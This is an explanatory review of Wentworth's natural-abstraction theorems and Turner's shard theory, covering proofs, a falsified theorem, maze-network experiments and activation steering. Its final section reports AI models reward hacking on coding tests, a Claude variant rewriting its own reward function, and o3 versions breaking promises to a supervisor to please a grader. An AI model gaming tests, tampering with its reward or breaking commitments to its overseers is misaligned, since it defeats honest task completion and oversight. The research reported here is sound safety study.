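Chan, Lang and Jenner's 2023 review separates two claims that readers often treat as one. One is the universality hypothesis, which holds that most minds, natural or artificial, learn roughly the same abstractions. An abstraction here is a summary that leaves out most of the detail. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair moves, because noise wipes out the effect of a single hair long before it reaches the mouse. A small robot avoiding the same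 cat would have reason to track the same things.

Wentworth's redundant information hypothesis proposes that these shared summaries consist of information repeated in many places. For example, an observer could work out how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but could not work out the velocity of one particular atom from a distant patch.

Universality could be true even if Wentworth is wrong about redundancy. Redundancy alone also doesn't determine which quantities become concepts. One patch of the gear is enough to work out the gear's speed and temperature, and therefore also the speed squared times the temperature, a quantity nobody has a word for. Wentworth therefore also has to claim that minds choose from a roughly discrete set of abstractions and ignore the endless mixtures in between.

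If the claims hold, they could help with alignment. People care about things like music and their families, not about arrangements of particles, so explaining what an AI system values requires an account of such higher-level things. A precise definition of abstractions might also let researchers find human concepts inside a neural network and check what each one refers to. Wentworth hopes that developers could then direct a system's planning at the concept of what people want. Wentworth's "Alignment By Default" describes the luckiest case, in which human values are themselves a natural abstraction.

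A reader replied to one of Wentworth's essays that even if "good" is a natural abstraction, "looks good but is actually bad" is probably one too. A developer who found something like "good" in a network would have to make sure it was not a mixture of the two.

### The telephone theorem

Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, an early result, is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line. It concerns a chain of systems in which each affects only the next, such as the state of a gas at successive moments. Information about the first system can be lost along the chain but never restored. Since the amount never rises and cannot fall below zero, it must settle at some level. Far enough along, whatever information is left passes almost perfectly from each system to the next.

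Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at MIRI, explained its appeal with the example of predicting the velocity of one particle in a box of gas after a very long time. With perfect knowledge of the starting conditions and enough computing power, someone could simulate every collision. Without both, they could do no better than a standard formula that depends on the average energy, because chaos would have destroyed the other useful information. A superintelligence that could not run the full simulation would also have to use energy, or something equivalent. Wentworth and Soares both hoped that concepts such as "tree" and "window" would be a little like energy in this respect.

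### Natural latents and a thousand coin flips

Wentworth's later work, much of it with David Lorell, relies on a simpler definition. A latent is a quantity that a mind uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. A latent is natural over several parts of a system if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** the parts are independent of each other once the latent is known.
- **Redundancy:** any one part is enough to recover the latent.

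The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. Every sizeable region gives the same reading, and someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing about one region from the positions of the molecules in another.

Suppose somebody flips a coin 1,000 times, and the two parts are the first 500 flips and the last 500. The coin lands heads 60% of the time. An observer who does not know this and sees 300 heads in the first half should expect about 300 in the second, so the halves are related. But an observer who already knows the bias learns nothing about the second half from the first, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly.

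If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is flipped 1,000 times, its bias approximately meets the redundancy condition, because either half of the flips is enough to recover it fairly well. The share of heads in 500 flips estimates the bias with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 0.022, so each half will usually give an answer between 56% and 64%.

With only three flips, each treated as a separate part, the bias no longer works as a natural latent, because a single flip reveals very little about it. Anything an observer could recover from one flip would carry at most one bit, and knowing it would leave the other flips related. Some systems therefore have no useful natural latent, and whether one exists can depend on how we divide the system into parts.

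Ordinary concepts are harder than coins. A single dog may have lost a leg, so it does not show what dogs are generally like. Wentworth and Lorell therefore use large random groups of dogs as the parts. This looks circular, because defining "dog" this way requires somebody to have already sorted out which things are dogs. Wentworth compares the problem to clustering, in which an algorithm assigns points to groups, recalculates what each group is like, reassigns the points and repeats until nothing changes. Such an algorithm usually settles on one of a few answers. One reader objected that somebody still has to choose which properties to compare. Wentworth agreed that this was a separate problem, and expected most reasonable choices to produce the same clusters.

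### What Chan, Lang and Jenner found

Chan, Lang and Jenner met Wentworth to check that they had understood him, and turned two of his proof sketches into formal proofs. One was for the telephone theorem, and the other was for his extension of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, a classical result in statistics. Roughly, if a few numbers can summarise everything a large data set reveals about some unknown quantities, the data must follow one of a family of simple distributions that includes the bell curve. Wentworth extended this to systems in which each part interacts with only a few others, with a limited number of exceptions.

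He had hoped to use the extension to show that natural abstractions always have a simple mathematical form. His proof turned out to be wrong, and he told the reviewers there was an 80% chance that the claim itself was false. His results connecting redundancy with other definitions of abstraction remained sketches, and the reviewers could not confirm them.

They also thought that even the proven theorems left out much of what the agenda needed. Wentworth measured how much information two minds share but not how hard it is to extract. Cryptographers use functions that scramble a message without losing any information, yet nobody can feasibly unscramble it. If one mind stores a concept and another stores its scrambled version, they share the concept by Wentworth's measure, but neither could make sense of the other. Wentworth agreed completely and said this problem had been his main work over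 the previous month.

Wentworth also agreed that his theorems concerned infinite limits while useful abstractions are finite. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but is lost in noise at the distance of another galaxy, so a theorem about what information survives over unlimited distances does not explain why anyone has the concept of a gear's speed. He said this was partly why he had not written full proofs. He expected the correct theory to be about finite approximations and saw little point in making the wrong version rigorous.

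Wentworth and the reviewers disagreed about how a system divides into parts. If two particles are either both near position +5 or both near −5, you can tell which side the pair is on from either particle, so that information is redundant. A physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. In that description, you can tell the side only from the centre of mass, so the redundancy is gone, although nothing physical has changed. Wentworth replied that physics is local, so the world itself provides a strong reason to divide it by region. One reviewer was not convinced, since physicists often use the centre of mass of a large group of particles, and many small local changes of description can add up to a large one.

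The reviewers objected most strongly to how Wentworth had described his results. He had written that the core theory was 80% nailed down and that it was basically proven that distant parts of the universe affect each other only through small summaries. The theorems did not address whether the summaries were small. Wentworth conceded that he had been "a bit overexcited" and had claimed too much.

### Relevance and method

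Chan, Lang and Jenner thought abstractions were an important subject for alignment and that it was good for somebody to work on them. They doubted that a theory of abstraction had to come first. They pointed out that measure theory gives probability rigorous foundations, but people can do a lot of useful probability without it. Wentworth thought researchers would see the need only after trying other problems in agent foundations and repeatedly getting stuck for lack of such a theory.

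The reviewers and Wentworth also disagreed about interpretability. The reviewers believed that existing research was already working out what the internal parts of networks represent, by tracing how a network transforms inputs that people understand. Wentworth replied that this had worked mainly for small, simple circuits, such as those that detect edges in images. He argued that a neural network is itself a circuit, so if understanding the inputs and the circuit were enough, interpretability would already be solved.

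The reviewers also criticized Wentworth's method on practical grounds. He thought universality should be tested by experiment, and had developed the theory partly to make such tests possible. In April, September and December 2021 he seemed optimistic about running them soon, but more than three years after the work began, there had been no major test. He had also suggested that mathematicians could tidy up his proofs, but the reviewers were the first to do this for the two main theorems, about 18 months after the theorems became public.

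Wentworth said he had run some simple checks the previous summer on networks that recognise handwritten digits. He ran experiments when they would help him find the right answer, and thought academics spent too much effort making their work hard to attack. The reviewers partly agreed, and one admitted adding material to papers only to protect them from criticism. But they thought greater precision would also have led Wentworth to true and useful results faster.

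This was much closer to an ordinary project review than anything the LTFF had published about Wentworth. Judging by their conclusions, the three reviewers might well have funded him but would probably have asked for experiments and more careful statements of what he had proved.

### Soares on markets and windows

Soares was more sympathetic to the aim than most reviewers would be, because he had worked towards it himself. He studied Wentworth's work for some time and once questioned him throughout a journey of about 36 hours. In his 2023 review, he praised Wentworth's intuitions and ambition but called the technical ideas he had examined "oversold and underwhelming".

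His clearest example was about markets. Wentworth had argued that a market is a better model of intelligence than a single agent, partly because a market will turn down a guaranteed gain. Suppose an alien offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3. Alice refuses, so the market refuses. The alien then offers one in which Alice gains $3 and Bob loses $1, and Bob refuses. Together, the two deals would have given each of them $2.

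Soares thought this showed only that Alice and Bob were poor traders. Capable ones would accept both deals and settle up between themselves, or sign a contract before knowing whom each deal would favour. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation, though Soares needed several attempts to explain the point. Soares saw the error clearly only after he had reduced the abstract claim to two people and two trades, and he thought too few people did this with Wentworth's work.

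His most serious objection was to a theorem about redundant information. If you repeatedly pick one quantity at random from a collection, forget its value and draw a new one based on what the others imply, any information that survives must have been stored in more than one place. Wentworth claimed that once you know this surviving information, you learn almost nothing more about the system from quantities far enough along any infinite sequence of them.

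Soares looked for small examples and learned that the theorem needed infinitely many quantities. He then built a case in which the answer for the infinite system differed from the limit of the answers for larger and larger finite systems. Physicists often use equations that work well for finite systems and ignore mathematicians' worries about infinity. Soares complained that Wentworth had done the reverse, since his theorem worked only in the infinite case and "There are only finitely many windows!"

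Soares also thought that the extended Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumed what most needed explaining. It starts from the existence of a short summary and derives the consequences, but Soares wanted to know why the world contains so many things that people can summarise briefly. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap in the current theorems.

Despite all this, Soares was on balance enthusiastic about Wentworth's directions, because he thought good research intuitions were harder to acquire than caution about one's own results. Trust-based funders make a similar judgement. But Soares did not expect the agenda to produce a workable account of human values. He guessed that any definition loose enough to include the concept of a window would admit a vast number of abstractions, and that a mind's design and training would determine which ones it used. Both reviews appeared in March 2023,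 four months before the LTFF made its $200,000 grant to Wentworth.

### The finite theorems of 2025

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) presents finite theorems with explicit error bounds. Two reasoners, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with completely different concepts. Alice wants to be sure that her concept can be worked out from any concept of Bob's that fully accounts for the connection between the two parts.

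Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure Bob's concept contains hers exactly when hers is a natural latent. Bob's concept accounts for everything the two parts have in common. Alice can recover her concept from either part alone, so the parts share it, and Bob's concept must contain it.

For the reverse direction, Bob is free to use a very unhelpful concept, such as a complete description of the first part. This accounts for the connection between the two parts, because someone who knows the whole first part has nothing more to learn from it about the second. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so she must be able to recover her concept from the first part alone. The same argument applies to the second part, so she can recover her concept from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

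The theorems also hold approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually agree, and disagree mainly when the coin is nearly fair. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first result, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. By the theorem, someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about twice that uncertainty, or 0.12 bits, about the result.

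This answers Soares's objection about finite cases, at least for translating concepts between minds. Another researcher has since proved the central theorem in *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, providing a useful independent check.

The theorems show what follows if windows have a natural latent, but not that they have one. They also leave two of the 2023 objections unanswered. First, Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob already agree on how to divide the world into parts, which was the point Wentworth had disputed with his reviewers. Second, Alice's concept is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, but computing that function could be as hard as breaking a cipher. Alice's and Bob's predictions need to agree only about the two parts in question, but even that agreement may fail when one of them is an AI system that predicts much better than people do.

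Some everyday concepts may not fit the definition. A single atom isn't enough to tell whether it belongs to a dog or a cat, because that information is in the arrangement of many atoms. Wentworth has acknowledged this and described it as an active topic. One idea is to require that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms are enough to recognise the dog. But the simplest version of this idea fails, because one can construct artificial systems in which any 2% of the parts reveal the answer and any single part reveals nothing.

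### A theorem that turned out to be false

The 2025 paper uses a strict form of redundancy, in which an observer can work out the latent from either part with little or no uncertainty. In a looser form, the observer may remain uncertain but would learn almost nothing more about the latent from the other part. The exact bias of a coin can satisfy only the looser form, since no finite number of flips reveals it exactly. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to prove that whenever a loose natural latent exists, a strict one that is nearly as good also exists.

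Wentworth and Lorell published a step towards this in 2025 as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Suppose two parts carry nearly the same information about a latent, and we replace the latent with a random version drawn using only one part. It seems obvious that the other part should remain almost as informative about the replacement. The paper offered a proof that the error would grow at most ninefold.

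About six weeks later, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold. They also found the mistake in the proof, which used a simpler formula for the error that is accurate only when the ratio of two probabilities is close to 1. Wentworth and Lorell had tried to ensure this by shrinking both probabilities, but that left their ratio unchanged. Further work produced cases in which the error grew without limit.

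Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical tests and taken them for rounding errors. After checking the counterexample, they wrote that they were more than 80% confident it was a "fundamental and fatal flaw for a pretty big chunk of our theory". The theorems in *Natural Latents* do not depend on the false result.

At the end of October 2025, Lorell proved a similar result using a different measure of error, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each of two distributions with their average, which prevents the extreme values that had broken the earlier theorem. Under this measure, each of the new latent's errors is at most five times the sum of the original errors. Lorell did not know whether the whole theory should switch to this measure, and wanted a better reason to choose one than that it made the proof work.

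In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood reported that he and Gillen were still working toward the main goal, a proof that a loose natural latent implies a strict one. Their partly manual search had found no counterexamples, and in every case they tried, the strict latent's error was at most twice the loose one's.

Gillen and Harwood could find the flaw because Wentworth and Lorell had published the whole argument. Gillen and Harwood then shared their own code so that others could check the counterexample. Outsiders could not have checked MIRI's undisclosed research this way. But finding the flaw still depended on two people choosing to spend weeks on somebody else's proof, much as the 2023 reviewers had done.

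### Condensation

The mathematician Sam Eisenstat published a related theory, condensation, in 2025. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) by imagining an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook is labeled with the questions it helps answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching label. The aim is to arrange the information so that clerks carry as few pages as possible.

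Suppose a question about fluids needs 10 pages of its own, a question about animal populations needs 8, and both need the same 6 pages on differential equations. The clerk would have to fetch these numbers of pages:

| Arrangement | Fluids only | Populations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook per question | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Everything in one notebook | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Separate notebook for the shared pages | 16 | 14 | 24 |

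The last arrangement is at least as good as the others whatever the visitor asks, and it puts differential equations in their own notebook. Ordinary data compression minimises only the total length, so it can leave everything in one unreadable block. Eisenstat also requires that every combination of questions be answerable with little reading, which favours dividing the information into meaningful pieces.

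Eisenstat proved that if two people both come close to the ideal arrangement, their pieces will approximately correspond. *Elementary condensation* (2026) points out that this strongly resembles Wentworth's hypothesis. A natural latent is a single summary of what several parts share, whereas a condensation can contain many pieces at different levels, such as facts about all animals, about mammals and about dogs. Any natural latent can be turned into a simple condensation. The guarantee for a condensation is a little weaker, because working out one person's concept may require both the other person's matching piece and the more general pieces above it.

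Condensation has some of the same limits as natural latents. Demski notes that it ignores how much computation is needed, that some data have no arrangement close to the ideal, and that the rule for fetching notebooks seems artificial. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), he adds that both theories start from the assumption that two agents already agree on a few variables, and are meant to show that the agents will share more abstract concepts too. Eisenstat reached a similar conclusion to Wentworth's from a different starting point, which makes Wentworth's direction look more promising. But both come from the same small community, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

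### Whether neural networks converge

Experiments on neural networks provide direct evidence about universality, and most of them come from outside Wentworth's agenda. The results that Chan, Lang and Jenner surveyed in 2023 are mixed, but some support universality. Different image-recognition networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. Researchers can also often match the internal representations of separately trained networks.

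Other studies found important differences between networks. The original 2015 study of convergent learning found some features in one network but not in others. In 2019 McCoy, Min and Linzen found that the language model BERT generalised differently across repeated training runs. Chan had also found, with Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda, that networks trained on a simple kind of algebra learned different representations even when they had the same design and saw the training data in the same order.

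*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh, Cheung and colleagues, is the best-known later case for convergence. They gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then compared which other items each model treated as most similar to a given item. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, despite being trained only on text. Huh and colleagues suggested that models are converging on a shared statistical representation of reality. But their best score was about 0.16 on a scale where 1 would mean a complete match, and they left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

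In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that the similarity scores commonly used to measure this convergence rise with network size even when the networks' representations are unrelated. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in the overall shape of the representations disappeared. Representations from image and text models still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those items were.

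Other critics accept that models converge but say they may be converging on a human view of the world, because today's systems have similar designs and all learn from photographs, text and code that people made. This matters for Wentworth because he wants to know whether a very different mind would share our concepts, and a model trained on human writing is a poor stand-in for one. The objection matters less for developers who only need to find human concepts in the systems they build.

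### Whether convergence supports the mathematics

Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues' work and the success of merging separately trained models as evidence that minds share concepts in practice. They use this evidence as a reason to look for a theory, not as a test of their own. Their only numerical example is Carol's coin.

If networks do converge, that is only weak evidence for Wentworth's natural latents, because it also supports other explanations that predict convergence. Huh and colleagues have a mathematical account based on how often events occur together, which doesn't use mediation or redundancy. Chris Olah and other interpretability researchers had proposed a form of universality after studying circuits. Philosophers had argued for much longer about whether nature has real kinds that any good description would reflect.

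An experiment could separate universality, the claim that different networks learn the same abstractions, from Wentworth's explanation that redundancy causes this. Researchers could create data with known natural latents, along with other features that are just as useful for prediction but appear in only one part of each example. They could then train networks of very different designs on the data. If Wentworth is right about redundancy, the networks should agree much more closely on the natural latents than on the other features. If they agreed equally on both, universality might still be true, but redundancy would not explain it.

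## Shard theory: its predictions and the experiments on neural networks

Shard theory is about what training does to a learner, so researchers can test it on existing neural networks. Turner and his collaborators published their main experiment about fifteen months after the first essays. People outside the agenda have since run experiments that bear on its central claim, that training with reward seldom produces a system whose main aim is reward.

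### How reward builds motives

Suppose a small child often finds sweets in a tin in her grandmother's kitchen. Each time she eats one, her brain's reward system strengthens whatever led up to it, such as noticing the tin and reaching for it. Eventually the sight of the tin is enough to make her reach. This motive to get sweets has little influence at school, where nobody gives her any. Her grandmother's smiles have built a second motive, to please her grandmother, and the two motives conflict when her grandmother says no.

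Other accounts of training imply different behaviour. If training had made the child a reward maximiser, she would really want activity in her reward system, and would happily swap the sweets for a device that stimulated that system directly. If training had given her a single fixed goal of eating sweets, she would pursue it as hard at school as in the kitchen.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, made the argument for AI systems. He was mainly thinking of policy-gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, the software lets the network act and then changes its internal numbers, or parameters, according to this rule:

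change in parameters = step size × reward × direction that makes the action more likely

Reward only scales the training update here, so the network need not observe reward or have any concept of it. Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the network is mostly processing rubbish and bins, so the update strengthens its handling of rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no existing motive to press it. It has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to care about the button and neglect the rubbish.

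Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. Many people expected training to produce such agents because it selects for high reward. Turner replied that selecting for one thing also selects for whatever goes along with it. If the goal in a game is the only red object, then training that rewards reaching the goal favours agents that seek red objects just as strongly. He added that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing people who care mainly about that. (An essay by Pope in the same series by Pope and colleagues is called "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI", but Turner needed evolution only as a counterexample to a general rule.)

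The essay first claimed that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022 Turner withdrew this as a general claim about policy-gradient methods and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. An update can change parts of a network that contributed little to the action, so the story about the child is a simplification.

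He also wrote in his footnotes that he thought most people who were not very hungry would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. By his own definition, that is the choice a reward optimiser makes. He conceded that people care about reward to some extent and expected AI systems to do so too, but only as a weaker, secondary motive.

Turner identified two situations that the essay had not fully dealt with. The first is an agent that trains on many unrelated tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets. Every task might strengthen a motive to get reward, while only one task strengthens each task-specific motive. The second, which Turner had not analysed, is training that starts with a language model already trained on text about the world. Developers now train their leading models in both of these ways.

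### What the theory predicts, and whether it predicts enough

The theory's most distinctive prediction is that a trained system will pursue different goals in different situations, and that its training history will explain which goal it pursues in each. A system with one fixed goal might fail in an unfamiliar setting, but it should not switch goals. The theory also predicts that researchers should be able to find one motive inside a network and weaken it without affecting the others, and that a system that understands its reward button will usually not try to press it.

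Lawrence Chan, who later co-wrote the review of natural abstractions, examined the theory's claims in December 2022. He sympathised with the project and praised its ambition, but complained that nobody had defined a shard precisely or described how to find one in a network. The theory also did not specify how much weight each shard has or how shards combine to produce a decision. Without these details, someone can explain almost any behaviour by supposing that there was a shard for it.

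Turner had already answered this kind of criticism. He wrote that shards activate only in situations like those in which reward strengthened them. People will obey cruel orders from a man in a lab coat, and the theory explains this by a lifetime of being rewarded for deferring to such figures. It would count against the theory if people became unusually obedient around chihuahuas. The theory therefore rules out some behavior, but only when researchers know the training history in some detail. Neural networks are the better test because researchers can often look up a network's training history, whereas they can usually only guess at a person's.

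Other critics thought the theory was right but not new. One complained that nearly all of its true claims were already in the neuroscience literature under other names. Another thought it merely restated the usual assumption among machine learning researchers that networks are collections of rules of thumb. Turner replied that he meant rules that interlock and gradually build up intelligence, not just shallow statistical tricks. The two views do differ, but an experiment would have to examine how a network develops to tell them apart.

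Chan also disputed the central claim about reward. When training covers one task, many things correlate with reward. As developers add tasks, fewer do, until a high score is almost the only thing that all the successes share. An agent that aims at the score then does better than one that aims at rubbish or red objects. This is the first of the two situations Turner had set aside, and it is the best theoretical reason to expect large AI systems to seek reward.

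Whether reward is the optimization target also depends on the learning method. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites an argument by the writer Gwern that it is for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments. Turner agreed that the ideal agent AIXI explicitly maximises reward, but thought this irrelevant to practical systems. In 2023 he added a note that his essay was about policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world.

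By then Turner had largely stopped writing about the theory. He later explained that he had burned out on trying to communicate it, and that more theory seemed less important when he had not yet confirmed that real systems develop several motives for different situations. He decided to test this by experiment.

### The maze experiments

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that Lauro Langosco's team had trained to find cheese in a maze. Turner supervised the work, and the LTFF partly funded it. The network has 3.5 million parameters and takes a small image of the maze as input. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares in the top right corner. Langosco's team had already shown that when the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the corner instead.

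The researchers tried to predict whether the network would go to the cheese or the corner. They ran it in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separated and the cheese was outside the corner block. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time, making a little over a third fewer errors than that guess. This shows that the network's choice depends partly on the layout of the maze.

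Straight-line distance to the cheese affected the network's behavior even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps needed to reach it. A planner that considered only the number of steps would treat cheese behind a nearby wall the same as cheese at the end of an equally long corridor. Mini and colleagues concluded that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's goal of pursuing it.

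The researchers then examined the 32,768 numbers, called activations, that the network holds about halfway through. These are arranged as 128 grids that each roughly correspond to a map of the maze. In 11 of the grids, the high values followed the cheese when the researchers moved it. To check that the network used this information, they replaced the values in those 11 grids with values from a different maze. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

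When the researchers set a single activation in one of the 11 grids to +5.5, the network often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This did not work everywhere, and it was harder to steer the network to places far from its usual route to the corner.

To measure this control, the researchers averaged the network's probability of taking the correct next step along the direct path to each target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 with one grid edited and 0.695 with all 11. Because the probabilities multiply, a network with exactly those odds at every step would follow a ten-step path straight to the target only about 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively, though it could still get there after a detour. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways that the researchers had not found.

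### Whether the maze network has shards

The maze results fit shard theory well. The network sometimes heads for the cheese and sometimes for the corner, depending partly on the layout of the maze. Both aims were correlated with reward in training, and researchers can alter one of them by intervening inside the network. These results are evidence against the idea that training gave this network a single simple goal.

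The results also fit accounts less ambitious than shard theory. The network might have a habit of moving up and right, plus a cheese detector that works poorly at a distance. Describing these as two shards would add nothing. The network might also follow one rule that weighs the two destinations by distance. Editing the cheese grids would redirect the network under any of these accounts, because all of them use the position of the cheese.

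The researchers chose the network because it was already known to split its behaviour in this way, so the split was not a new prediction. The experiments also provide little evidence about reward maximisers, because the network was only ever rewarded for reaching cheese and had no reward button to press. A harder test would start with an untrained network. Shard theorists would predict from the planned rewards which motives it will develop and when each will operate, then train it to check those predictions.

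Testing Chan's complaint by experiment would also require a definition of a shard that a computer could apply. One forum writer has proposed grouping the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a network's parameters and counting each recurring pattern of change as a shard. This definition would make the experiment possible, although the patterns might not look like motives.

### Activation steering

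The maze researchers also controlled the network in a simpler way, which became better known than the theory. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They called the difference the "cheese vector". Adding a multiple of such a vector while a network runs is called activation steering:

new activations = original activations + *c* × (activations for A − activations for B)

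A and B are two inputs that differ in one respect, and *c* sets the strength and direction of the change to the activations. Suppose one activation is 4 with the cheese present and 1 without it. The difference is 3, so with *c* = −1 the researchers subtract 3, which turns the 4 into a 1. At the start of the same maze, this exactly reproduces the activations of a maze without cheese, so the network predictably ignores the cheese there. Two other results are more informative: the vector continued to work as the network moved around, and a vector from one maze could work in another.

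The researchers made a second vector for the corner by comparing a maze with a version whose top right point was higher. They measured the effects in 100 mazes.

| Change | Effect at the fork |
|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Much less likely to head for the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | No effect on heading for the cheese |
| Add the corner vector | More likely to head for the corner |
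| Subtract the corner vector | No less likely to head for the corner |
| Subtract the cheese vector and add the corner vector | Both effects at once |

The last row is the study's best evidence for separate motives, since the two changes did not interfere with each other. The second and fourth rows are harder to explain if each vector represents the strength of a motive, because turning a motive up and down should then have opposite effects.

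Turner, Thiergart, Udell and others applied the formula to language models in 2023. They ran GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", and added a multiple of the difference in its activations while it continued another text. The model then tended to continue hostile openings affectionately. Steering it towards a topic, such as weddings, also improved its predictions of text on that topic. A 2024 paper by Nina Rimsky, Turner and others averaged the difference over many pairs of prompts to reduce the effect of any one pair's wording. Adding this average changed how often Meta's Llama 2 models showed a particular trait, such as flattering the user.

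Steering proved less reliable in later tests than these examples suggest. Daniel Tan and colleagues reported in 2024 that the same vector could have a strong effect on some inputs and the opposite effect on others, and that such failures were common for some traits. In AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of ways to control a model's output, writing the instruction in the prompt worked better than every method tested that changed activations. Steering is still useful in research for testing whether a pattern inside a network affects what the network does, but it has been less convincing as a way to control deployed models.

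### How much of this belongs to the theory

Steering would almost certainly exist without shard theory. Nishant Subramani and two colleagues published work on steering vectors in language models in May 2022, two months before the shard theory series began. Mini and colleagues cite that work as the source of the term "steering vector". They also cite Kenneth Li and colleagues, who used a similar method in 2023 to make a language model's answers more truthful. Neither team was part of Turner's agenda. Habryka considered steering an obvious thing to try.

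The theory influenced what Turner's group looked for. People who expect a network to contain several adjustable motives have a reason to try adjusting one, and the maze paper describes its method as using the network's "internal motivational API", a set of controls for its motives. But the theory does not seem to have led the researchers to predict the results with much confidence. They wrote that they were surprised that the network behaved sensibly with extra numbers added to its activations, and that the two vectors did not interfere with each other.

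Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud, Turner and others published in 2024, is closer to the theory's original question. In ordinary training, every example can change every part of a network. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes, so developers can choose which parts learn from which examples. For instance, they can direct what a language model learns from texts on a dangerous subject into one region and then delete that region. The first experiments used fairly small models. The method does not require a network to have shards, though someone who thinks training builds motives piece by piece might well want to control where each piece goes.

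Whether Turner's theory or his ability produced these methods hardly matters to a funder who trusted him, since the money paid for both. It matters more to someone deciding whether to fund other people's further work on shard theory. The methods are good evidence that Turner's group could find useful experiments, but weak evidence that the theory is true.

### Whether language models come to seek reward

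By 2025, language models trained with reinforcement learning often cheated on programming tasks, for example by writing code that returned the answers a test expected without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, and many people asked Turner whether it proved him wrong.

Turner answered that the term covers two different things. A model that finds an unintended way to pass a test is gaming the task's specification. A model whose goal is the reward signal itself would try to tamper with whatever produces it, or search for inputs that maximize it. He had denied only that training would make reward a model's primary goal, and nearly all the known cases were specification gaming.

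He also pointed to an earlier Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in far fewer than 1% of trials. Turner took this low rate as support, though the experiment also showed that a model can tamper with its reward without being directly trained to do so.

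Critics replied that the distinction makes little practical difference. A deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite, and a model that does whatever scores well may be dangerous for much the same reasons as one whose goal is reward. This is a fair objection to using Turner's essay as reassurance, but it does not affect his narrower point that the definition of reinforcement learning does not imply reward maximisation.

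Turner has withdrawn one of his arguments, which was that a system would have no concept of reward early in training and would therefore form other motives first, as children do. A language model is trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already produce thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it.

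*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) presents a way to test a model's motives without relying on what it writes about them. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented documents, giving the copies opposite claims about what earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores the model's outputs. If the two copies then behave differently, beliefs about the grader must be affecting their behaviour. The researchers put the claims in training documents because a capable model might suspect a test if it saw them in a prompt.

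They applied this to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had made its supervisor a promise that it could keep only by leaving the task unfinished.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
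| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 programming tests, the late version also favoured the grader's supposed preferences, on matters such as quotation marks, over those of users or developers more than the early version did. When the documents described a conflict only between users and developers, the model's choices changed comparatively little during training. In a separate experiment, training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to hack rewards raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

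This is the best evidence so far against Turner's expectation that reward would be a weak, secondary motive. The behaviour also comes fairly close to meeting his own definition of a reward optimiser. When the late version believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, even though that meant not finishing the task. But the documents may have made honesty more salient in general, since even the early version broke fewer promises after reading either set than before.

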